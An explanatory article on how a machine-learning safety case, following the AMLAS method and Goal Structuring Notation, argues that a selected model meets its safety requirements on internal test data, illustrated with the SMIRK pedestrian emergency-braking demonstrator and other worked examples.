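# Arguing in a safety case that a machine-learning model meets its safety requirements on internal test data

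## What does the claim say, and what must a reader know to follow it?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards and regulations call for one. The argument is harder to build when part of the system comes from machine learning (ML). Engineers fit a model to examples instead of writing out the rules for the component's behaviour, so nobody can check the result line by line against a specification. Among other things, the developers have to show that the model they chose meets the requirements from the safety analysis on examples it did not learn from.

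The claim is that the selected model satisfies its machine-learning (ML) safety requirements on the internal test data. The wording follows AMLAS, the University of York's method for arguing that an ML component is safe, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The selected model is the one chosen from many candidates, with its settings fixed and any filter attached. An ML safety requirement is a measurable requirement on the model's behaviour that engineers derive from the hazards of the whole system. The internal test data are a finite set of examples that the development team kept out of model development and then used for its own testing. The safety case needs separate claims, each with its own support, that the requirements are the right ones and that the model will do as well in use.

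A safety case needs this claim even though an independent team will test the model again later. Hawkins and colleagues rely on the independent tests to show that the model meets each requirement. They use the internal tests as part of showing that the development was sound, much as a safety case for ordinary software covers how people wrote it as well as the final checks. The internal tests also determine whether a model goes on to independent testing. If no candidate passes, the developers go back to collecting data or to the requirements, and the independent testers' data stay unseen.

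### The argument and its notation

In safety work an argument is a connected series of claims that together establish an overall claim, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing such an argument as a diagram, with six kinds of element. All six appear in this invented argument about a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images for a car's emergency brake:

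1. Goal: the detector meets its safety requirements on the internal test data. Context: the list of requirements, the set of test images and the version of the detector.
2. Strategy: take the requirements one at a time.
3. Assumption: the engineers who analysed the car's hazards derived the right requirements.
4. Solution: the test report, which gives the missed pedestrians and false detections for each requirement.
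5. Justification: the test images are numerous and varied enough for those counts to settle the matter.

A goal is a claim. The context fixes what its words refer to, so that nobody can later swap in a different model or a different set of images. The strategy explains how smaller claims, here one for each requirement, together support the larger one. "Solution" is the standard term for a piece of evidence. A justification gives a reason for a step. An assumption is a statement that the argument deliberately leaves unsupported, often because another part of the safety case deals with it. In a diagram, goals are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms, and solutions are circles, while assumptions and justifications are ovals marked with an A or a J.

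A reviewer can challenge each line separately. For example, the test report may be accurate while the fifth line is false because all the images come from one sunny afternoon.

### How a model learns from examples

AMLAS mainly concerns supervised learning, in which developers start from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input with the correct output, such as an image with the position of the pedestrian in it. An unknown rule *f* connects inputs to outputs, and learning means finding a function *h* that comes close to *f*. A training program measures how far *h*'s outputs are from the correct ones, a quantity called the loss, and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to reduce the loss.

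Developers usually train many candidate models, varying the type of model and the training settings. The candidates also differ because training involves chance. A pedestrian detector attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each pedestrian it reports, and the developers choose a decision threshold below which the system ignores the report. A higher threshold brings fewer false reports but more missed pedestrians, so the claim has to be about a model with a fixed threshold.

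Developers want a model to generalise, which means performing well on inputs that played no part in training. Models usually fail to do this because of overfitting, in which they learn incidental details of the training examples, such as noise from a particular camera, along with the features that matter. An overfitted model scores well on the examples it learned from and badly on new ones. A score on training data therefore provides almost no support for a safety case, so developers have to hold some data back from training.

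### Three sets of data

Hawkins and colleagues ask for three separate sets. They differ in who sees them and when.

- Development data: the development team has these from the start. It trains candidate models on one part and uses the rest to tune settings and thresholds.
- Internal test data: the same team runs these through a candidate that it already believes to be good enough. No candidate may have learned from them.
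- Verification data: people independent of the development team hold these, and run the model on them only after the developers have put it forward for release.

The third set, the verification set, is kept secret from developers because if they know of an example on which the model fails, they can find a model that gets it right without fixing the general weakness behind the failure. The people who collect this set look for realistic ways to make the model fail, so hard cases are over-represented, and a lower score on it than on the internal test data need not mean that anything has gone wrong. The internal test data has weaker protection, since developers may use it to test one candidate model after another. This can lead to data leakage, in which information from the test data influences how the model is developed.

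The vocabulary can mislead readers from either machine learning or safety engineering. In ML practice, the "validation set" is the part of the development data used for tuning. To a safety engineer, validation means checking that requirements, or a finished system, serve the real need. Hawkins and colleagues use the word in this second sense when they tell engineers to validate requirements by expert review or simulation. The "test set" in an ML paper is whatever data was held back for the final score. The term doesn't specify who had seen the data, so it may match the internal test data, the verification data or neither.

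*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) uses both vocabularies to describe SMIRK, a simulated pedestrian emergency-braking system with a public safety case. SMIRK's developers set the decision threshold, 0.448, on 27,843 "validation" images, which belong to the development data. Their "test set" was the internal test data. Engineers from a partner company who had not helped develop the model then led the work on the verification data.

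### Counting hits and misses

A pedestrian detector draws a rectangular box around each person it finds, and counting its hits requires a rule for how well a box must fit. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the box is 20 pixels off, the IoU drops to 2,000 ÷ 6,000, or 0.33. Borg and colleagues require an IoU of at least 0.5, so only the first box counts as a hit.

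Under that rule, there are three things to count. A true positive is a predicted box that fits a real pedestrian. A false positive is a predicted box that does not, for example because it surrounds a traffic cone or sits too far from the person. A false negative is a pedestrian whom no predicted box fits. A badly placed box therefore counts as two errors, a false positive and a false negative. Borg and colleagues define a false negative more narrowly, as a pedestrian for whom the model predicted no box at all. But their true positives and false negatives add up to exactly the number of pedestrians in the set, which fits the wider definition.

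Three measures follow from the counts:

- Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).
- Recall is the share of pedestrians that the detector found: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- False positives per image is the number of false positives divided by the number of images.

The table applies them to SMIRK's internal test data, for the model without its extra filter. The right-hand column covers only the images in which the pedestrian is entering or leaving the camera's view, so that the pedestrian's box touches the edge of the picture. Borg and colleagues call these pedestrians occluded.

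| | All images | Occluded pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 139,526 | 778 |
| True positives | 134,948 | 609 |
| False positives | 711 | 16 |
| False negatives | 191 | 169 |
| Precision | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| Recall | 0.999 | 0.783 |
| False positives per image | 0.005 | 0.021 |

For all images, precision is 134,948 ÷ (134,948 + 711) = 0.995 and recall is 134,948 ÷ (134,948 + 191) = 0.999. There are 711 false positives in 139,526 images, or about one in every 200 images.

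The table has no row for true negatives. A program that gives each image a single label, "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", has true negatives, which are the empty images it correctly labels as empty. A detector produces boxes, and every image contains an enormous number of places where a box could be and rightly is not. Any count of these would depend on which empty boxes somebody chose to list, so two familiar measures can't be used meaningfully. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, has true negatives in its numerator, so a long enough list would bring any detector's accuracy close to 100%. The false positive rate, false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives), has them in its denominator. Borg and colleagues give the lack of true negatives as their reason for using false positives per image instead.

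### Why a high score is not a safety claim

The overall recall of 0.999 is correct, but it is an average over a test set in which occluded pedestrians are rare. They appear in about one image in 180, yet they account for 169 of the 191 misses (right-hand column of the table), and the model fails to find more than a fifth of them. A person stepping into view from the side is an important case for an emergency brake.

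The overall precision hides a similar problem. SMIRK's internal test data contain two simulated people and two kinds of object, spheres and cones. Borg and colleagues report results for the two people separately, and subtracting these from the totals leaves 1,000 images of spheres and cones, in which the model falsely detected 688 pedestrians. The only object in the development data was a cylinder. Precision was still 0.995 because about 97% of the test images contain a real pedestrian. The developers had expected trouble of this kind and added a filter that rejects images unlike the training data, which removed these false positives within the 80 metres that the requirements cover. They needed the internal test data to learn how much depended on that filter, and the overall precision alone would not have shown it.

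Errors that count the same in a score can differ greatly in the harm they do. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a model that misreads a 40 mph sign as 30 or as 70 makes one mistake either way, but reading it as 70 is more dangerous. Some counted errors pose no danger. Borg and colleagues show a predicted box much larger than the pedestrian inside it, with an IoU of 0.4. It counts as a false positive, but if the pedestrian were on a collision course, the car would be right to brake.

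A performance figure becomes part of a safety claim when someone has worked out from the hazard what it must be. Paterson and colleagues do this for an illustrative stop-sign detector. They start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which could be based on a careful and competent human driver, and combine it with the number of signs a car is likely to pass. The car can miss a sign in some frames because the camera captures many frames of each one. The distance at which detection must begin depends on the car's top speed and how well it brakes in bad conditions. The resulting requirement is to detect the sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

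They also require that the chance of reporting a sign that is not there stay below 1% in each frame. At ten frames a second, a model just under that limit would still report a nonexistent stop sign about every ten seconds, so the limit is safe only if the software that controls the car waits for several frames to agree before it brakes.

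## How is the argument about internal testing built?

Developers can test a model against a requirement such as detecting a stop sign in 95% of frames. The test becomes part of a safety case when they also state which model they tested, on which images, how they arrived at that model and why they consider the results good enough. AMLAS provides an argument pattern for this, a GSN diagram with blanks in curly brackets, such as "{ML model}", that each team fills in for its own system.

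Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS in February 2021. In *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021), they warned that nobody can assure the safety of a system without first establishing justified confidence in its ML. AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside ordinary development, and the team ends each stage by filling in a pattern. The completed patterns make up the safety case for the ML component. The table gives the top claim of each pattern, in simplified wording, from the version that Paterson and colleagues published.

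| Stage | What the team does | Top claim of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out which of the system's safety requirements fall to the ML component | The component satisfies those requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Turns them into measurable requirements on the model | The model, as developed, satisfies the component's requirements |
| 3. Data management | Collects and checks the three sets of data | The data are sufficient |
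| 4. Model learning | Trains, tests and selects a model | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Model verification | Tests the selected model independently | The model satisfies one ML safety requirement (repeated for each requirement) |
| 6. Model deployment | Installs the model in the system and tests the combination | The component still satisfies its safety requirements once it is in the system |

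The claim about internal test data belongs to Stage 4.

### From candidate models to a finished argument

AMLAS gives a letter to every document, data set and model that the stages use or produce. Borg and colleagues count 34 of these artefacts in the 2021 version. Stage 4 uses or produces eight of them:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Create candidate models | ML safety requirements [H], development data [N] | Candidate models, model development log [U] |
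| Test the candidates | Candidate models, internal test data [O], requirements [H] | Internal test results [X] |
| Select one | Internal test results [X] | Selected model [V] |
| Fill in the pattern | Blank pattern [W], with [O], [U], [V] and [X] | Model learning argument [Y] |

These letters follow the lists of inputs and outputs that Hawkins and colleagues give at the start of the stage. Their running text mistakenly uses [H], the requirements, for the internal test data and [M], a report on the data requirements, for the selected model, so a team that copied the letters from the text would attach its evidence to the wrong documents. The text also refers to model creation as Activity 5 instead of Activity 10.

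The developers begin by choosing a type of model. Hawkins and colleagues mention decision trees for medical prognosis, where clinicians can see the basis for each prediction, and deep neural networks for camera images. The developers then train many candidate models with different settings and take precautions against overfitting, such as early stopping, which ends training when the loss has barely changed for, say, ten rounds. In a development log, they record each decision, the reason for it and its effect on the model. For example, they might record the decision threshold and that they chose it to keep false positives in the development data below a certain number.

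Next, the team runs the candidate models it considers good enough on the internal test data. Developers can't trace a trained model's failure to a faulty line of code, as they usually can with ordinary software, so they look for what the failures have in common. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a model fails more often on images taken in bright sunlight, and the team may have to go back to Stage 3 and collect more such images. The report on the internal tests has to include the results and the team's judgement of whether they are sufficient for the requirements.

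Several candidate models may meet the requirements, and the developers then have to choose which one to release. Suppose a model sorts objects into ten classes and must reach a minimum accuracy on each. Five candidates exceed every minimum, but each does best on a different class, and the preferred one may change between country roads and city streets. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting the candidates by missed signs and false detections and choosing one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other candidate does better on one count without doing worse on the other. Several candidates can be Pareto optimal, so the developers still have to decide which kind of error is worse for the car. They record their reasons in the development log.

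### The model learning pattern, element by element

The last step is to fill in the pattern. It has one top claim and two branches, one for the internal tests and one for the way the team developed the model. Written as an outline, with the wording slightly shortened, the 2025 version looks like this:

- G4.1 (goal): The development of the learnt model is sufficient.
  - C4.1 (context): the model.
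  - S4.1 (strategy): Argue over the sufficiency of the development, within the constraints of the target deployment.
    - C4.2 (context): those constraints, such as performance, cost and computing resources.
    - G4.2 (goal): The selected model satisfies the ML safety requirements on the internal test data.
      - C4.3 (context): the internal test data.
      - J4.1 (justification): why the internal test results indicate that the model satisfies the requirements.
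      - Sn4.1 (solution): the internal test results.
    - G4.3 (goal): The approach to developing the model is sufficient.
      - G4.5 (goal): The type of model is appropriate.
      - G4.6 (goal): The model's parameters are appropriate.
      - G4.7 (goal): The development process is appropriate.
      - Sn4.2 to Sn4.4 (solutions): the development log, once for each of these three goals.

There is no G4.4 in either the 2021 text or the 2025 diagram.

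G4.1 is a modest claim because it concerns the quality of the development, not the safety of the car. Without it, the test results and the account of the development would be two separate claims, and a reviewer would not know what they were meant to establish together. The strategy, S4.1, states that the argument has these two parts. Without the strategy, a reviewer cannot easily check whether the parts cover everything required to support G4.1.

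C4.1 has to describe the model exactly, including any filter. Without its filter, SMIRK's detector mistook far more objects for people, and a safety case that gave only the detector's name could present the good results of one version as evidence for the other. C4.3 has to identify the exact set of images. Otherwise a team could remove the images that caused a bad result without changing the wording of G4.2.

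A reviewer needs C4.2 to tell whether the team had a good reason for passing over a more accurate candidate. The most accurate one may be too slow for the car's computer or too expensive to run. Borg and colleagues note that the YOLO family of detectors, which SMIRK uses, comes in several sizes, and the larger networks are more accurate but slower. Paterson and colleagues accept that speed and expense affect the design, but they want the team to show that the safety requirements are not compromised.

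The pattern has no context for the safety requirements, so "the ML safety requirements" in G4.2 refers to the list in the Stage 2 argument. Requirements often change during a project, so it helps to state in G4.2 which version of the list applies. G4.2 also covers all the requirements in one claim, whereas the verification pattern has a claim for each. The single claim makes it easier to overlook a failure on one requirement when the results on the others are good.

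Sn4.1 is the evidence for G4.2, and J4.1 gives the reason that evidence is relevant. If SMIRK's developers had reported only the overall recall, a reviewer would still need to know why it was reassuring when so few of the images show an occluded pedestrian. That explanation belongs in J4.1 and may concern the number of test cases, their variety or the choice of measures.

The three goals under G4.3 ask why the team built this model in this way, and Paterson and colleagues sketch how the stop-sign project might answer:

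- Type of model (G4.5): The developers choose YOLO because others have used it successfully for driving, and they note its known problems in the log. Without this goal, a team could use a type of model with a familiar weakness that the test images happen not to expose.
- Parameters (G4.6): The developers start from the parameters of a detector built for an autonomous truck and continue training from there, which saves time and computing. They believe that the two vehicles meet similar scenes. Without this goal, a reviewer might never learn that the model had an earlier life in a different vehicle.
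- Process (G4.7): The developers use several training techniques, including image mix-up, which blends training images together. If nobody has combined these techniques before, the team has to show that they still work together. Without this goal, the reviewer would see the final model but not the decisions and failed attempts that led to it.

All three goals depend on the same log, in which the developers justify their own choices. An entry shows that they had a reason, but the reason may be poor. In the truck example the reason is only a belief, and a reviewer could object that a truck's camera usually sits higher than a car's. A measurement would answer that objection better than a longer explanation. Paterson and colleagues ask the team to record the performance improvement it observed when it introduced a training technique, and doing the same for the starting parameters would help.

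### Why good test results need the other branch

One reason to ask how developers made a model that has passed its tests is that it may have passed for a reason that will not hold in use. Hawkins and colleagues describe a training set that mixes real photographs with images from a realistic simulator. The simulated images include more of the dangerous situations, which are hard to photograph, but they also contain small flaws that the simulator introduces. A model can learn to fit these flaws along with the features that make a situation dangerous. If the internal test data come from the same mixture, they contain the same flaws, and the score will not reveal the problem. A reviewer can at least raise the problem if a development log describes the mixture and the precautions against overfitting.

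Another reason is data leakage. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues pointed out in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (2020) that test data can't count as independent once its results have guided development. A reviewer can see from the log how much they did. Changing the model ten times in response to the same test images leaves more room for doubt than testing it once at the end.

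The development branch is not enough on its own either, because training involves chance and only a test of the selected model shows how well it performs. If the model misses its requirements on the internal test data, G4.2 is false and the team must go back to an earlier stage, however good the log is. If the results are excellent and the log is thin, G4.2 may still be true, but the reviewer has less reason to expect the model to perform as well on other images.

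### Where the argument joins the rest of the safety case

In AMLAS, the direct evidence that a model satisfies its safety requirements comes from Stage 5, not from the internal test results. The central claim of the Stage 2 pattern, G2.2, is that the ML model satisfies the ML safety requirements. Beneath it, G2.4 covers performance, meaning how often the model is right, and G2.5 covers robustness, meaning how well it copes with inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, such as images in fog. Each individual requirement then leads to a claim in the verification pattern, which the Stage 5 evidence supports.

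G2.2 has two contexts, the model (C2.2) and the data (C2.3), and the link to each carries a small black square called an assurance claim point. The square marks a place where someone could reasonably ask for more confidence, so the safety case includes a separate argument there. The model learning argument attaches to the square on the link to the model, and the Stage 3 argument about the data attaches to the one on the link to the data. The 2021 guidance and the 2025 paper by Paterson and colleagues both use this arrangement.

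Good internal results can't make up for a model's failure on the verification data, because they aren't part of the support for G2.2. If the model passes verification but the team has lost its development log, G2.2 still has its evidence, but the reviewer has one less reason to trust the model. A team with too few verification tests can't count its internal results as extra ones, because the verification pattern includes a separate goal, G5.2, that verification is independent of development.

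G4.1's position also helps explain its modest wording. At that point in the safety case, the reader is asking whether the model was developed soundly rather than whether it is safe, so the claim is only that "the development of the learnt model is sufficient".

### Does the model "meet" the requirements, or do the results "indicate" that it does?

AMLAS is less consistent about the strength of the claim. According to Hawkins and colleagues, one objective of Stage 4 is to create an argument that clearly justifies that the model "meets" the ML safety requirements. A weaker objective is to use the internal test data to assess how far the model can meet them. In the argument pattern, claim G4.2 adds the qualification "when using the internal test data", and justification J4.1 has only to explain why the results "indicate" that the model satisfies the requirements.

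The requirement for the stop-sign detector applies to any stop sign on the car's planned path, but the internal test data are a fixed set of images. The team can check by counting whether the model detected the sign in 95% of the relevant frames in that set. They can only infer from the count whether the model will do so on the road, and that inference can be wrong even if the count is right. Hawkins and colleagues leave the demonstration on inputs that were absent from development to Stage 5, so "meets" in the Stage 4 objective can reasonably mean only "meets, as far as the internal test data can show".

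A team should therefore use the wording of G4.2 in its safety case, not the wording of the objective. If it writes without qualification that the model meets its requirements, it claims in Stage 4 what only Stage 5 is supposed to establish. A reader who sees both claims may then believe there are two independent demonstrations.

"Indicate" also sets no minimum, since nearly any respectable result indicates something. Hawkins and colleagues wanted the results to be "sufficient to indicate" that the model satisfies the requirements, which at least raises the question of how much is sufficient, but the J4.1 box in the 2025 diagram has only "indicate". Developers can fix this by writing down before the tests which results would make them withhold the claim. J4.1 can then refer to a limit that the model could have failed to reach.

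### Earlier and rival patterns

The practice of treating the model as a context with its own supporting argument is older than AMLAS. In 2019 several of the AMLAS researchers published a pattern for ML in medical diagnosis, using a system that detects retinal disease. They emphasised that any claim about a model's performance needs further arguments to justify confidence in it, but described those arguments only briefly. Picardi and colleagues worked them out in 2020. Their top claim is that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements in the defined operating context. They attach a confidence argument to each item that the claim depends on: the operating environment, the requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification evidence. According to Borg and colleagues, these patterns later became AMLAS.

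The 2020 version organises the confidence argument for the model around three qualities. The model should perform well, be robust and be interpretable, so that people can understand the basis of its outputs. Internal test results appear under performance, in a "model performance report". AMLAS replaced this with the division between testing and development approach, and moved robustness and interpretability to the safety requirements in Stage 2. This is tidier, because a team now has to connect each quality to a hazard before it counts as a safety matter.

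The learning argument lost two useful claims in the process. One was that the performance measures are appropriate for the requirement. In AMLAS the team must address this in justification J4.1 or in the report on the internal tests. A GSN goal can have subgoals and evidence beneath it, while a justification is only a statement, so the claim is now easier to overlook. The other was that the team has identified real-world situations in which the model is not robust. The Stage 4 pattern doesn't require a list of known weaknesses, but a team could sensibly add a goal for this beside G4.2. For SMIRK, an obvious first entry would have been pedestrians at the edge of the picture.

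Other researchers have published argument patterns that are not part of AMLAS. Borg and colleagues mention one by Wozniak and colleagues (2020), who demonstrated it on pedestrian detection, the same task as SMIRK's. Like the AMLAS patterns, it is reusable for ML-based systems, and it belongs to a broader approach to producing a safety case. It addresses whether developers have implemented the safety requirements correctly in an ML component, which is closer to AMLAS's G2.2 than to the model learning argument. The pattern could therefore overlap with AMLAS on the main claim without giving a reviewer the same account of how the model was developed.

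Paterson and colleagues discuss further alternatives, including a template that calculates failure probabilities for ML components and another for systems in which a separate monitor checks the ML component. They object that these alternatives give no guidance on linking the proposed structure to the activities of ML development. They developed the competing AMLAS method, but their criticism identifies a real advantage of its pattern, in which each piece of evidence corresponds to a lettered artefact produced in an earlier step. There is still limited evidence that AMLAS improves safety cases. Paterson and colleagues cite projects that have applied it and say their own evaluation is continuing.

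The 2025 paper left Stage 4 essentially unchanged, with the same three activities and the same claims. The main addition was to Stage 6, where the team now also records its assumptions about the hardware and the conditions of use, which raised the number of activities from 17 to 18. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy still distributes the method through its web page, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, which links to three worked examples: a satellite system that detects wildfires, a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, and SMIRK. The sepsis program uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) has since adapted AMLAS to that kind of learning.

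## How is each test result tied to a requirement?

A figure such as "0.42% false positives" means little until a reader can trace it back to the accident that the engineers want to prevent. The chain between them has five links. In simplified form, one of SMIRK's chains looks like this:

1. Hazard: the car fails to brake for a pedestrian.
2. Requirement allocated to the component: the part of the system that recognises pedestrians identifies each one in time for the car to brake.
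3. ML safety requirement: the model misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
4. Acceptance criterion: on the internal test images of pedestrians within 50 metres, the number missed divided by the number present is 7% or less.
5. Result: the model missed 173 of 58,050 pedestrians, or 0.3%.

Hawkins and colleagues deliberately keep ML technology and measures out of the allocated requirement, so it would be the same if the component were an ordinary program. The ML safety requirement turns it into something developers can measure, because risk generally can't be read directly from a model. The acceptance criterion adds the formula, the images and the pass/fail rule. None of the lettered AMLAS artefacts is a list of acceptance criteria. Under the guidance, the measures only have to suit the requirements, and the team only has to judge whether the results are sufficient. A team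 could therefore produce every AMLAS document without writing down its criteria.

The meaning of a requirement can change as engineers turn it into more specific requirements and tests. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the requirement that a component identify pedestrians in their correct position becomes a rule that a predicted box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that encloses the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues adopted the same 10% rule for SMIRK, but applied it to the data labels. For the model's own boxes, they accept an IoU as low as 0.5. A box that is 10% too wide and 10% too high has an IoU of 1 ÷ 1.21, or 0.83, so SMIRK's test accepts boxes that the original rule would reject.

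### Deriving a limit from a tolerable accident rate

The best support for a limit is a calculation that starts from the hazard. Paterson and colleagues describe such a calculation for stop signs but leave out most of the figures. The table works through one for a pedestrian emergency brake, using only invented numbers.

| Step | Invented figure | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable rate of collisions because the system missed a pedestrian | 1 per 100 million km | |
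| How often a pedestrian enters the car's path | Once per 100,000 km | 1,000 encounters in 100 million km |
| How often the driver brakes in time without help | 9 times in 10 | 100 encounters left to the system |
| How many of those the system may miss | 1 | 1% of encounters |
| The detector's share of that 1%, with the rest kept for the radar and brakes | Half | 0.5% of encounters |

The detector may therefore miss one pedestrian in 200. Internal tests usually count images, though, and the car sees the same pedestrian in many of them. Suppose the car has time to examine five images and brakes if the detector finds the pedestrian in at least three. The detector then fails if it misses the pedestrian in three, four or five images. If it misses with probability *q* in each image, and a miss in one image makes a miss in the next no more likely, the chance of failure is

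10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵.

With *q* = 8%, this comes to 0.45%, just inside the limit, so the requirement could be to find the pedestrian in 92% of images.

But misses in successive images are seldom independent. If a dark coat against a dark hedge hides a pedestrian in one image, it probably hides them in the next four. In the extreme case, the detector either finds a pedestrian in all five images or misses them in all five, and it can then be allowed to miss at most 0.5% of images. The same tolerable accident rate therefore gives a limit of 8% if misses are independent and 0.5% if they always occur together. A team can avoid much of this problem by setting the requirement for whole sequences of images.

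The detector's limit also depends on how often the driver brakes in time. Hawkins and colleagues warn engineers to take account of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automatic system. If drivers with an emergency brake become less attentive and brake in time only seven times in ten, the system has to deal with 300 encounters instead of 100, and the detector's limit falls from 0.5% to about 0.17%. A second, independent sensor that could also trigger the brake would allow a looser limit.

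The tolerable rate comes from outside AMLAS, which takes the system's risk targets as an input. Hawkins and colleagues list the usual sources: the performance of an existing system, safety standards, and the judgement of experts and users who know the setting. An engineer may get some of these numbers wrong, but the calculation lets a reviewer dispute them one at a time.

### Limits from an example and from human experts

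SMIRK's best-known limit, a requirement to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%, has a different origin. Borg and colleagues took the figure from the AMLAS guidance, which gives an accuracy of at least 0.93 as an example of a performance requirement. They then checked it empirically, in a feasibility analysis and later in tests of the whole system. They adapted most of SMIRK's requirements from earlier work on pedestrian detection at crossings, partly so that other researchers could compare results. That is a reasonable choice for a demonstrator that its developers say should never be used in a real vehicle.

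The system tests give little evidence about a detector that only just reaches the 93% limit, because the detector they used was far better. SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, but its detector had found 99.8% of the pedestrians within 80 metres in the internal test data. Hawkins and colleagues suggest validating requirements by simulating a system that meets them. Here, engineers could randomly discard 7% of the detections and run the scenarios again, then repeat this with consecutive detections discarded. If the car still braked in time, they would have a reason for choosing 93%.

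The system tests also showed that some accidents would happen whatever the detection limit. SMIRK hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios even though it braked at once. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second.

A limit can also come from the people who already do the job. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with a model that sorts patients with retinal disease into four groups: urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only. Sending an urgent patient away for observation is worse than doing the same to a semi-urgent one. The developers vary the threshold at which the model calls a case urgent. For each threshold, they plot the hit rate (the share of urgent patients the model identifies) against the false alarm rate (the share of other patients it wrongly calls urgent). The result is a receiver operating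 characteristic (ROC) curve. A perfect model would reach the top left corner, with every urgent patient found and no false alarms. A star on the curve marks the acceptable trade-off for this system.

Eight specialists then classified the same test cases. Each specialist appears on the plot as a single point. The model outperformed any specialist whose point is below or to the right of the curve. The confusion matrix counts each kind of mistake separately. The model classified urgent patients as routine 13 times, and one specialist did so 20 times.

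Such a comparison sets a limit only once the developers decide which specialist the model has to match. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weakest of the eight finds 85% of urgent patients and the strongest 97%, at similar false alarm rates. "As good as a specialist" could mean either. Hawkins and colleagues accept that there may be no single comparator when human performance varies this much, and conclude that developers may need several criteria. The developers should also choose the comparator before they see the curve, because otherwise they can pick a specialist whom the model happens to beat.

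A human comparator has an advantage over a borrowed figure because it comes from the same task and, in this case, the same patients. But whether the specialists' error rate is tolerable still depends on what happens to a patient after a wrong referral and whether another clinician checks the decision.

### SMIRK from hazard to verdict

SMIRK's radar tracks objects in front of the car and calculates the time to collision. When this falls below four seconds, the system passes the camera image to the detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a filter checks whether the image resembles the training data, and simple rules check that the detection is physically plausible. If both checks pass, the car brakes with full force. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in several requirements.

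The operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which the developers designed the system, is deliberately small. It consists of rural roads in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, a workshop on hazards identified two:

- Missed pedestrian: SMIRK fails to brake. The severity is very high, but the driver can usually still brake.
- Ghost braking: SMIRK brakes when it should not. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it.

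The system safety requirement, that SMIRK brakes "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, covers both missed pedestrians and ghost braking. Borg and colleagues split it into two requirements for the component. The component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports a time to collision below four seconds, and it must reject false positives that don't resemble the training data. The second requirement doesn't cover all ghost braking. A scarecrow might look enough like the simulated people for the filter to accept it, and the car would then brake for it even though the component had met the requirement.

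Six performance requirements and four robustness requirements come below these. The table compares them with the results on the internal test data, using the criteria that Borg and colleagues applied.

| Requirement | Criterion applied | Detector alone | Detector and filter | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy | True positives in at least 93% of images | 96.0% | 95.9% | Met |
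| 2. False negative rate of at most 7% within 50 m | False negatives in at most 7% of images | 0.28% | 0.31% | Met |
| 3. At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | Same | 0.42% | 0.012% | Met only with the filter |
| 4. In 99% of five-image sequences, at most one miss within 80 m | At most 3% of sequences with two or more misses | 0.21% | 0.24% | Met |
| 5. Position correct to within 50 cm, up to 80 m away | Same | Largest error 12.7 cm | Largest error not reported separately | Met |
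| 6. At least 10 images per second | Same | Outside the internal test | Longest time 51.6 ms, in system tests | Met, on other evidence |
| Robustness: all situations in the ODD, and any upright pose, size or appearance, within 50 m | No numerical limit | Recall of 99.7% or more in six slices, 78% for occluded pedestrians | 99.7% or more in the same six, 76% for occluded pedestrians | Judged met, but open to challenge |

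A slice is a subset of the test data whose examples share a property relevant to safety. The six slices with high recall contain near, far, running, walking, male and female pedestrians. The images contain no children because the developers reserved the only simulated child for the verification data.

Processing speed depends on the computer and the surrounding software as well as the model, so internal test images alone can't show whether requirement 6 is met. Ten images per second allows 100 milliseconds per image, and the longest processing time in the system tests was about half that. A safety case should cite those tests, rather than the internal results, as evidence for this requirement.

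### Why the claim has to name the detector and the filter together

SMIRK's developers chose a decision threshold of 0.448 to keep the detector at or below 0.1% false positives per image on the development data. On the internal test data, the same threshold produced 0.42%, more than four times the limit. The detector alone therefore does not meet all its safety requirements on the internal test data.

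The filter that fixes this is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Because it learned from the training images, it rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK rejects a detection if the difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004. With this filter, only 13 false positives remained within 80 metres. In all of them the detector had found a real pedestrian but drawn the box around them badly, so none would count as ghost braking.

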